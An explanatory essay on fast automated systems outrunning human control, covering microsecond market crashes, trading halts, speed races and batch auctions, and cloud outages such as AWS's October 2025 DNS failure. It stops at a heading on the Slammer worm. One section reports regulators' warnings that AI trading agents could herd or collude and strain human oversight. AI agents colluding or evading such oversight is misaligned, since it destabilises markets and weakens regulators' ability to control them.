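The Flash Crash lasted long enough for people to watch it happen, but Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for similar events too short for anyone to notice in time. A journal published the paper the following year as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. They counted each case in which a share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total and in less than 1.5 seconds. Between 2006 and 2011 they found 18,520 such crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day.

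They then examined the distribution of event sizes. The sizes of events lasting longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern common in financial markets, in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular ratio. The fit broke down when they included shorter events. The change began at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and about 950 for spikes. The paper compares the figure for crashes with the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate, which is roughly the same. It interprets the change to mean that below this threshold people no longer take part and machines alone set prices.

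The paper also models why prices should jump more often in a market of machines. Each trader follows strategies based on the last few price moves. A program that has to act very quickly can consider only a few moves, so it has few strategies available. With a memory of three moves, the model allows 16 strategies, so 1,000 traders would average about 60 per strategy and often buy or sell together. With a memory of 12 moves, there are 8,192 strategies, and crowding is rare. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings four times as large in the crowded market, but only twice as large in the uncrowded one.

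The match with human reaction time is suggestive, but the researchers did not know who made the trades, and they acknowledge that they may need that information to choose between explanations. Golub, Keane and Poon offer a more mundane explanation. They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010 and traced 68 per cent to one type of order, the intermarket sweep order.

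American rules generally prevent an exchange from executing a trade if another exchange displays a better price. A sweep order lets a trader avoid waiting for that check. He may take all the orders on one exchange, provided that he simultaneously sends orders to the others for the shares quoted at their best prices. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange. Suppose buyers on exchange A offer $10.00, $9.90 and $9.80 for a share, and buyers on exchange B offer $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98. One impatient seller with a large sweep order can crash the price on A by 2 per cent, to $9.80, while the buyers at $9.99 on B are still waiting.

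In one example from Golub and colleagues, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds on 7 October 2008, and 57 of the 58 trades came from sweep orders. Johnson and colleagues had argued against regulatory causes because spikes were about as common as crashes, so a rule that affects only falling prices could not be responsible. That argument does not apply to sweep orders, which can move prices up or down. But Golub and colleagues could not classify 28 per cent of the events, and the order type does not explain why so many traders were in such a hurry.

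More recent data favours a cause that both accounts share, a shortage of waiting orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. In both years the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to involve little trading. The researchers conclude that the price falls through holes left by cancelled orders, whether people or machines cancelled them.

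If they are right, fast machines do not necessarily start these events. But whatever the cause, nobody can intervene in an event that lasts a second and a half. Most of the prices also stayed at their new extreme immediately afterwards, and the next 50 to 100 trades largely determined whether they would recover, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

### How well trading halts work

American exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it required the Dow Jones index to fall by at least 10 per cent. The index fell by almost 9 per cent in the flash crash, so the circuit breaker did not trigger. In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing individual shares for five minutes after a move of 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced this rule with limit up-limit down, which sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and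 forbids trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also lowered the market-wide thresholds. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent.

The new rules had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when the market opened sharply lower and they triggered more than a thousand pauses in one day. Many of these affected exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Normally, when a fund becomes cheaper than the shares in it, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the prices match. They could not do this safely when they did not know what some of the shares were worth or when they could trade them again. Many funds fell much further than the shares they held. Each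 pause protected one security but made others harder to price, so the rules themselves put related securities out of step with one another.

China had a worse experience with trading halts. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a market-wide breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell through both thresholds. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

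The likely reason is the magnet effect, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled in 1994. Someone who plans to sell this afternoon and sees the index down 4 per cent, with a halt due at 5 per cent, has good reason to sell immediately in case selling becomes impossible. If enough people do this, their sales trigger the halt. In terms of the delay formula, the halt was meant to give people time to respond, but the prospect of it shortened the doubling time of the fall. China's thresholds were so close together that when trading resumed with the index down 5 per cent, it was already near the final one. The wider American spacing seems to work better. In March 2020 the 7 per cent threshold halted trading on four days, and the market did not reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of them, though it is hard to credit the halts without knowing what would have happened had there been none.

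Sandberg proposes that the condition for an automatic trigger should be necessary and sufficient for the problem it is meant to stop, and that it must be possible to measure well. The condition in the 10 per cent rule of 2010 was not necessary, because a serious crash could happen without meeting it. The condition in China's 5 per cent rule was not sufficient, because the country's volatile market could fall that far without needing a halt. On 24 August 2015 the condition was hard to measure, because a fund's recent price was a poor guide to the value of the shares it held. The Chicago breaker came closest to meeting all three requirements, because it reacted when the next trade was about to jump several points, a direct sign that too few orders were left.

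### Halts for AI agents

Regulators are now discussing whether markets need similar protection against AI agents, programs that can devise and carry out a trading strategy by themselves. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that it was testing whether such agents would herd, or all trade the same way at once. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach.

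Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed autonomous AI in trading in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's June forum in Sintra (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used it mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If AI agents respond similarly to the same prompts or events, they could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden suggested that the simulations could also test possible safeguards. These include building public policy aims into the agents' objectives, and circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market.

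She also said it was unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* treats the speech as a possible change of policy, since the Bank had said for years that its existing rules were enough. CNA adds that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had called for tighter safeguards earlier that month because AI agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight.

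*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch in September. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

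It is hard to choose what should trigger a halt. Breeden described a halt for when "faulty AI models cause market meltdown", but the programs of 2010 caused a crash without being faulty. Testing each agent separately could therefore miss the danger. A halt triggered by prices would not require anyone to identify the cause, and it would apply to agents as it does to everyone else, with the drawbacks seen in 2015 and 2016. A kill switch for AI agents alone would require exchanges to know which orders came from them. It would also remove any buying the agents were doing, and the E-mini fell fastest in 2010 when hardly any buy orders were left.

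## The race for trading speed and attempts to slow it

High-frequency traders keep buying faster equipment long after the extra speed has stopped benefiting the market, because many opportunities in electronic markets go entirely to whoever reacts first. A firm that stops buying speed loses those opportunities to its rivals. Some exchanges have tried to weaken this race with rules that deliberately slow trading. Unlike circuit breakers, which act only after a price has moved sharply, these rules apply to ordinary trading all day, which makes them the most direct test so far of a speed limit on computing.

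### Why firms keep buying speed

Suppose two equally fast firms compete for opportunities worth $10 million a year, and the first to react takes each one. On average they earn $5 million each. Now a supplier offers both of them slightly faster equipment for $3 million a year. A firm that upgrades alone wins every time. If both upgrade, they are equally fast again and split the prize as before. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars:

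| | B keeps its old equipment | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its old equipment** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 7 |
| **A upgrades** | A earns 7, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

A and B each earn more by upgrading, whatever the other does. Both therefore upgrade, and each ends up with $2 million instead of $5 million. If only one firm went back to its old equipment, it would lose its remaining $2 million. If a third firm joins on the same terms, the three spend $9 million a year competing for $10 million.

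In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013, published in a journal in 2015) compared the E-mini, the Chicago futures contract at the centre of the Flash Crash, with a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index. When the price jumps in Chicago, the New York price is briefly out of date, and a fast trader can buy in one place and sell in the other. These price gaps typically lasted about 97 milliseconds in 2005 and about 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each gap did not shrink, because the size of the gap depends on how far the Chicago price has jumped, not on how fast traders respond.

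Faster equipment therefore did not eliminate the reward for being fastest. In 2010 Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster. The public benefit was that New York prices became accurate about 90 milliseconds earlier, which would probably not change any investor's or company's decisions.

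Sandberg adds two reasons why firms may spend too much on speed, even by their own standards. When the fastest firm takes most of the gains, a firm can benefit from operating at unprofitably high speeds for a while to drive out slower competitors. Firms that expect hardware to keep improving may also plan for more speed than turns out to be worthwhile.

### Where the prize comes from

Much of the money comes from market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the spread, the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $10.00 when news from another exchange makes them worth $10.05. It sends a message to withdraw the offer, while ten other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all eleven firms are equally fast, chance decides the order,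 and the market maker is too late ten times out of eleven.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay before a message or a reaction takes effect. Unlike insider trading, it requires no secret information, since everyone sees the same news at the same moment. Budish and colleagues trace the problem to the exchange's rules, which treat time as infinitely divisible, so one message always comes first, however small the gap. "First come, first served" worked differently on a trading floor, because nobody could tell which of two brokers had shouted a microsecond earlier.

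The market maker passes the cost on to every investor by widening its spread. If it loses 5 cents a share on one trade in twenty, it has to earn about a quarter of a cent more per share on each of the other nineteen.

### Counting the races in London

For years nobody could say how common these races were, because ordinary market data includes only orders that succeed in trading, joining the queue or leaving it. It omits the failed attempts of traders who lose a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this with the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which the FCA used its legal powers to obtain. The records cover 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to failed requests.

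A firm that tried too late to buy at an outdated price received a notice that its order had expired, and a market maker that tried too late to withdraw a quote received a rejection. The researchers looked for moments when several firms aimed at the same share, price and side of the market, and some succeeded while others failed. They measured the sequence in which messages arrived at the outer edge of the exchange's network, the last point at which a firm's own speed matters.

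Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, in which light travels one or two kilometres along an optical fibre. With margins this small, in about 4 per cent of races the winner's message arrived after the first loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it sooner.

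Races accounted for about 22 per cent of the trading volume in these shares. The proportion rises to 44 per cent if messages arriving within 3 milliseconds of each other count as a race. The average race was worth about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later.

These small sums add up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to roughly $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure is much less certain than the British one because it assumes that race profits are related to trading volume and price swings elsewhere in the same way as in London in 2015.

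The races cost investors about 0.0053 per cent of the value of trades made outside races. That is 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase, and the researchers agree that households need not worry about it. For a pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares, it comes to £53,000. The average spread was only a little over 0.03 per cent, so the researchers calculate that ending the races would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper. This estimate assumes that market makers would pass the whole saving on to their customers.

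### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges stop trading continuously and hold an auction at short, regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second. It would work like this:

1. During each interval, the exchange collects orders without showing them or matching them. Traders can change or withdraw their orders until the interval ends.
2. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price, and finds the price at which the two amounts meet.
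3. Everyone who offered to pay at least that price buys, and everyone who offered to accept that price or less sells, all at the same price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, each gets a share of the trade, and it makes no difference which arrived first within the interval.
4. The exchange publishes the result and carries the remaining orders over to the next auction.

A small speed advantage then almost never matters. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if news breaks so late in the interval that its order gets in and theirs do not. In an interval of 100,000 microseconds, that happens to one piece of news in 20,000.

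The auction also makes firms compete on price instead of speed. The market maker whose $10.00 offer is suddenly worth $10.05 now has the rest of the interval to withdraw it. If it fails to, the other firms have to outbid one another for the shares instead of buying them at $10.00. A bid of $10.01 loses to one of $10.02, and so on until the price is close to $10.05. The market maker therefore sells at nearly the right price, and the other firms gain little from being faster.

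In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argued that continuous markets rest on the false assumption that computers and communications are infinitely fast. When a burst of messages about one share arrives, a continuous exchange has to process them one at a time, while an auction gives its computers a fixed period to catch up. Budish and colleagues expected market makers to offer more shares once they no longer feared reacting too late, which would make very brief crashes less likely. That fits the evidence that such crashes tend to happen when few orders are waiting, but it remains a prediction.

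The proposal has drawbacks. An investor would not notice a wait of a tenth of a second, but a firm that buys on one exchange to sell on another needs both trades to happen together. If only one exchange adopted auctions, it might lose such firms to competitors. Exchanges also earn money from speed by renting out space next to their computers and selling their fastest data. Aquilina and colleagues note that those who profit from the race have good reason to defend the present rules.

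Taiwan's stock exchange long traded in batch auctions, in later years holding one every five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading and kept auctions only for special moments such as the opening and the close. The exchange wanted quicker trades and rules more like those of other large markets. Its experience shows that a national stock market can run on batch auctions, and that speed races were not the exchange's main concern.

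It is weaker evidence on whether auctions make trading cheaper. The switch came in the week when share prices around the world reached their pandemic low, so comparing spreads before and after mixes the effects of the new rules with those of the panic. Taiwan's interval was also five seconds, fifty times the proposed tenth of a second, so its investors gave up far more immediacy than the proposal would require.

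### The 350-microsecond delay

The American exchange IEX kept continuous trading but made every incoming order pass through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays the order by 350 microseconds. The SEC allowed IEX to open as a stock exchange in 2016.

IEX's delay helps market makers because the exchange's own software does not have to wait. When a price starts to move on another exchange, the software detects the change and reprices or cancels outdated quotes on IEX before orders sent to exploit them leave the coil. An equal delay alone would not help, because a market maker's cancellation and a rival's order would both wait 350 microseconds and arrive in the same sequence as before. Signals take between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the New Jersey data centres that house American exchanges, according to Judge Robin Rosenbaum (2026) in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S.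 Securities and Exchange Commission*, so a delay of 350 microseconds is just long enough to cover the slowest of these signals.

The market maker therefore no longer has to be the fastest firm. The delay slows one set of machines just enough for another machine to keep up, but it does not restore human control, since a person takes hundreds of times longer than 350 microseconds to react to anything.

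In 2020 the SEC let IEX apply the same protection to publicly displayed share orders. Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency traders, challenged the decision and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022. IEX has remained a small exchange, however, so firms still have a strong incentive to be fast on other exchanges.

The dispute then moved to options, contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but some 1.5 million options, and one change in a share price can force a market maker to update hundreds or thousands of quotes. Slower market makers have more quotes exposed and so could lose more. The SEC approved a new exchange, IEX Options, in September 2025. It has the same 350-microsecond delay and an optional tool that cancels or reprices a market maker's outdated quotes, according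 to Global Trading's *SEC approves IEX Options launch despite “Citadel’ securities campaign*.

Citadel, which handles about 30 per cent of trading in American share options, called IEX's plan an "unprecedented quote-canceling scheme", according to Perera (2025), in *Citadel Securities Asks 11th Circ. To Scope SEC's IEX Order*. An investor may see a price and send an order, only to find that the exchange has already withdrawn the quote. The software must predict price changes from quotes on eleven other exchanges, and each wrong prediction could cancel a good offer. The SEC itself acknowledged that the design directly benefits some market makers over other traders, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*.

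On 29 May 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Citadel's challenge. Writing for three judges, Rosenbaum found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage discourages many market makers from offering to trade options. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reports that the court cited letters from Citadel's smaller rivals, which had an interest in the outcome. The ruling also puts investors' losses at more than $5 billion a year, an estimate it attributes to the FCA. The figure therefore almost certainly comes from the extrapolation from London share trading, and it is weak evidence about American options.

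The judges had to decide whether the SEC had enough evidence for its approval. That is an easier test than whether the delay will make options cheaper to trade, which only trading data can show. IEX planned to open the exchange later in 2026, and in October OCC (2026), which settles U.S. options trades, announced that it would settle trades for IEX Options.

### Delays that exempt some traders

A simpler way to protect market makers is to let them skip the delay. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds, but it exempted large orders that only wait for someone else to trade with them, so a market maker could withdraw such an offer while a buyer's order was still delayed.

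Critics objected that the delay protects market makers from ordinary investors as well as from faster rivals. If a pension fund splits a large purchase between Alpha and three other exchanges, the other three parts trade at once, and market makers on Alpha see those trades and raise their prices before the fourth part gets through. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, concluded that market makers on Alpha gained from the delay while trading in the Canadian market as a whole became more expensive. A Bank of Canada working paper, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence that market-wide trading costs had changed. Alpha introduced a new fee structure at the same time as the delay, which makes the delay's effect hard to isolate.

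American regulators have been wary of unequal delays. In 2020 the SEC rejected a four-millisecond delay on the Cboe EDGA exchange that would have applied only to orders that trade immediately against a waiting quote. IEX's coil delays all orders equally, although the exchange's repricing software gives an advantage to the quotes it protects.

### Do fast traders earn their keep?

High-frequency traders say that their speed makes trading cheaper for everyone. A market maker that can withdraw an outdated quote in time takes less risk, so it can offer a narrower spread. Sandberg cites research from 2011 that supports part of this claim, and he attributes the growth of high-frequency trading largely to better liquidity and more informative prices. The head of one industry group went further and called widespread latency arbitrage a myth.

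Aquilina and colleagues accept that trading costs much less on electronic markets than it did on the old trading floors. But most of that improvement had come by the mid-2000s, when firms still measured their speed in milliseconds, so it is evidence that automated trading lowered costs, but hardly evidence that the later race over microseconds did. Batch auctions and IEX's delay would both still allow automated market making.

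In the London records, the six most active firms accounted for about 80 per cent of the trading against waiting quotes in races, but they had posted only about 42 per cent of the quotes that were hit. They exploited outdated prices much more often than they offered them. Even the fastest market makers lost money when a race broke out over their quotes, so they too had to recover those losses through wider spreads.

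### Speed inequality

Speed differences can also shut people out. Sandberg argues that where the fastest firm takes everything, firms may neglect quality and safety because speed matters more. Older systems tend to be slower, so a firm that cannot afford to replace them falls further behind, and the cost of catching up keeps newcomers out. He sees a similar danger in races between AI developers.

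In London, the same six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for 87 per cent of the losses, so they mostly raced one another. They still needed slower firms to trade against, because firms outside the six had posted 58 per cent of the quotes that were hit. Slower market makers can protect themselves by widening their spreads or offering fewer shares, but they then win less business. IEX told the SEC that the number of market makers in American options had fallen over time and that their spreads had almost doubled in a decade. This claim should be treated with some caution because the exchange was arguing for its own product.

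Sandberg also points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange. This favors having fast systems deal mostly with each other and as little as possible with people, just as engineers design programs to make few requests to slow components. Share trading has already moved a long way in this direction. An investor who wants to buy a large block of shares usually gives the order to a program, which splits it up and trades with other programs.

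## The October 2025 Amazon cloud outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, two programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) erased the internet address of one of the company's main databases. In this failure of asynchrony, the programs did the same job at different speeds, and the slower one undid the work of the faster one. AWS rents computers, storage and databases to other organisations, so the fault quickly spread to their services, including Medicare platforms, Zoom, Venmo and WhatsApp (Axios, 2025). Engineers found the cause within an hour and repaired it within three, but the outage lasted more than 14 hours.

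### How Amazon automated its addresses

Computers on the internet reach one another by numerical address, while people and programs mostly use names. The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns a name into an address. If a name has no address in the directory, nobody can connect to the service using that name, even if the service is working.

The name that failed belonged to the Northern Virginia region's DynamoDB, a database that many AWS customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. The name points to hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests over many servers. Their addresses and capacities change constantly, so Amazon automates the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs involved, the Planner and the Enactor. The Planner regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic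 each should get. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, and each applies the newest plan to the directory. If one copy fails, the others keep working.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, added some details in a talk, which Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides as an automatically generated transcript. The Enactors do not communicate with one another, because every extra connection could also fail. Instead, an Enactor has to take a lock before it changes an address, so only one can change it at a time. The others wait and try again.

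### How an old plan replaced a new one

Howard illustrated the failure with invented plan numbers, which make the sequence easier to follow:

1. One Enactor picked up plan 110, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began working through the list of addresses. It then failed to get the lock several times in a row, which was very unusual, and fell far behind.
2. Meanwhile the Planner kept writing new plans. A second Enactor picked up plan 145 and quickly applied it to every address.
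3. The slow Enactor finally got the lock for DynamoDB's main address and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. It had compared the plans only once, at the start, when plan 110 really was the newer one.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. Plan 110 was old enough to delete, although it was now in use. Deleting it removed every address and left the directory record empty.

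The next plan should have soon repaired the damage. But with each update, the Enactors also saved the current plan as a fallback, and that plan no longer existed. Their code could not handle a missing plan, so every later update failed until people intervened.

The slow Enactor's delay was dangerous only because the rest of the system was fast. An Enactor running half an hour late would be at most one plan behind if the Planner wrote one plan an hour, but 30 behind if it wrote one a minute. In the second case, the clean-up might delete the Enactor's plan as too old.

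### Why recovery took so long

All times in the table are Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record becomes empty and new connections fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS record as the cause |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
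| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers again, within limits |
| 10:36 a.m. | New servers get their network settings at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends, by AWS's reckoning |

An earlier timeline from Amazon differs slightly, putting the diagnosis at 12:26 a.m. and the return to normal at 3:01 p.m.

The volume of warnings partly delayed the response. Howard said hundreds of alarms went off for his team alone. One pointed directly at the cause but got lost among the rest. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the Enactors, which had broken. The records were named with long random identifiers, which make no difference to a machine but slowed down tired engineers at night.

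AWS spent most of the remaining twelve hours clearing backlogs. It manages its physical servers through leases, short-term registrations that its software has to renew every few minutes. A server without a lease keeps running its existing work but cannot take on any more. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out during the night. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all, and the queue grew so long that requests expired before the software could complete them. New attempts then joined the queue, so the software made no progress. AWS had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the machines that ran the software, which emptied the queues.

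The next backlog caused a second timing failure, in which new servers started before their network settings arrived and some failed automatic health checks. The health-check system removed working equipment from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and became overloaded in the process. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The leases had expired gradually, so repairing the DNS record earlier would have left fewer of them to renew and probably shortened the later stages of the outage.

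### Why distant machines have no shared "now"

A message describes the world as it was when the sender wrote it. A message between two data centres 100 kilometres apart is about half a millisecond old when it arrives, and queues and retries can delay it by minutes. A program can therefore check that something is true and act on it after it has become false. Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first.

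Better clocks help only a little, because clocks on different machines always disagree slightly, and a program can still pause between reading the time and acting. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without relying on clocks. One event comes before another if both happen on the same machine in that order, if the first sends a message and the second receives it, or if a chain of such steps connects them. If no chain connects two events, neither could have influenced the other, and their order is undefined.

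Lamport's method gives each machine a counter. The machine adds one for every event and attaches the number to every message it sends. A machine that receives a number higher than its own moves its counter past that number. If one event could have influenced another, it therefore always has the lower number.

A common protection against stale writes uses numbers in a similar way. Each record stores the version number of the last change and refuses any older one. In Amazon's case it would have worked like this:

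1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 110 while the record shows plan 109.
2. The fast Enactor writes plan 145, and the record stores the number 145.
3. The slow Enactor tries to write plan 110. The directory compares 110 with 145 and refuses.

The comparison and the write have to be a single operation, or another change can happen between them. Amazon's lock already worked this way, since an update went through only if the lock was still in the state the Enactor expected. But the lock controlled which Enactor could write and did not check the plan's age. Version numbers also make it slightly harder to return to an earlier plan on purpose, because an operator who wants to restore plan 144 has to reissue it as plan 146. The clean-up would need a separate check of whether a plan is in use at the moment of deletion.

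Ordinary tests often miss such errors. Howard said that engineers might run a test a million times without hitting the sequence of events that causes the failure. After the outage, his team built a mathematical model of the system so that software could check the possible sequences. They found that the original design was correct, but the code had drifted from it over the years. Amazon switched off the address automation worldwide on the day of the outage and had it running again everywhere, with the error fixed, by 28 October.

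### Two faulty updates that spread too fast

Amazon's outage began when one program fell behind, whereas two other large failures each began when a faulty file reached almost every machine before anyone could see its effects.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a file describing new methods of attack. The file told CrowdStrike's software to read a 21st input when the software supplied only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had affected 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 a minute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did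 not repair the others. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of working installations was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days later.

A policy record with some blank fields caused Google Cloud to fail worldwide on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says the record reached every region within seconds and made the software that approves requests crash repeatedly. Engineers began investigating at 10:53 a.m. Pacific time, four minutes after the trouble started, and found the cause within ten minutes, according to ilert. But most regions did not recover until 12:48 p.m., and the incident ended at 1:49 p.m., according to a copy of Google's preliminary report in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). BTW Media reported that the failure affected more than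 50 cloud services. In the larger regions, programs overloaded a database by all contacting it at once as they restarted, and Google's public status page depended on the failed systems, so the first notice came about an hour late, according to a later BTW Media article.

### Staged release and its cost

Engineers limit such failures with staged releases. They send a change to a small group of machines, watch for trouble, and extend it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to only 1% of the affected computers before stopping, it would have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

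Both companies already released their program code in stages, but they treated the data that the code reads as less risky and sent it everywhere at once. CrowdStrike now releases these data files in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

With four stages six hours apart, the last group gets an update 18 hours after the first, and a defence against a new attack becomes less useful the longer it is delayed. In December 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, was hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular programming tool, when a change to its security settings cut off, for about 25 minutes, 28 per cent of the applications it serves. Less than three weeks earlier, another instant change had caused an outage of more than two hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*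 (2025) concluded that near-instant worldwide changes are useful but "rarely necessary", and promised to release settings in stages as well.

How long to wait between stages of a release depends on how quickly a fault would appear. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers soon after they loaded it, so even a short pause after the first group would probably have caught the error with little loss of protection. Google's fault was harder to catch because a staged release tests only what the early machines actually do. The faulty code went through a region-by-region release without trouble because no policy record had yet made it run. According to a copy of Google's report posted on Ventrata's status page, a switch that turned the new feature on gradually would have exposed the error in testing.

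### Outages in 2026

On 20 February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up task deleted internet addresses that customers were using, much as Amazon's had done. Cloudflare (2026) counted 1,100 withdrawn blocks of addresses, and CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes. The task was part of the safety programme that Cloudflare had announced in December 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Cloudflare Faces 6-Hour Global Outage from BYOIP Config Error*. Cloudflare now describes that programme as complete.

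On 30 September a staged release failed at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The *Azure status history* (2026) explains that Microsoft had paused updates to its network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to the cloud. When the pause expired, a large number of updates resumed almost together and overloaded the system that supplies the gateways' settings. Some gateways also reported that they were healthy before they had those settings, so the update moved on to their backups and both were out of action at the same time. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, these gateways went back to the last settings that had worked, and their connections returned. An old record would likewise have been much better for DynamoDB than an empty one.

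Microsoft's largest outage of the year began on 12 November and affected email and other office services in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026) reports that Microsoft has provisionally traced it to a hidden flaw in a July update to its gateway servers. The flaw did no visible harm until extra traffic arrived while some capacity was missing. As servers failed, automatic switching moved their users to the remaining ones, and more than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. Because the fault took four months to appear, no practical waiting period would have caught it.

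A power failure, rather than a software update, caused an outage at a London data centre on 20 October. When the outside power failed, the generators did not start, and the batteries ran out in seven minutes. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a standby supply restored power about an hour after the failure. This was a direct loss of control, because staff needed far longer to switch supplies than the batteries lasted.

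It is unclear whether such failures are becoming more common. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large providers between January and 10 November 2026, and 62 since January 2020. The average for 2020 to 2025 was therefore about seven a year, less than half the 2026 figure. But the comparison depends on what the tracker counts as major and whether it covered the earlier years as thoroughly. Its 2026 total also includes power and cooling failures.

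## Software flaws: attack in minutes, repair in weeks

Attackers often start using a software flaw within days of its becoming known, and sometimes before a fix is available, while the organisations at risk usually need weeks to install the fix, or patch. Security specialists track time to exploit, which ends when someone first uses the flaw to break in, and time to patch, which ends when the owners of the affected machines have installed the patch. In recent years, time to exploit has fallen and time to patch has risen. AI has now made flaws much quicker to find, which adds to the work of the people who repair them.

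### The Slammer worm

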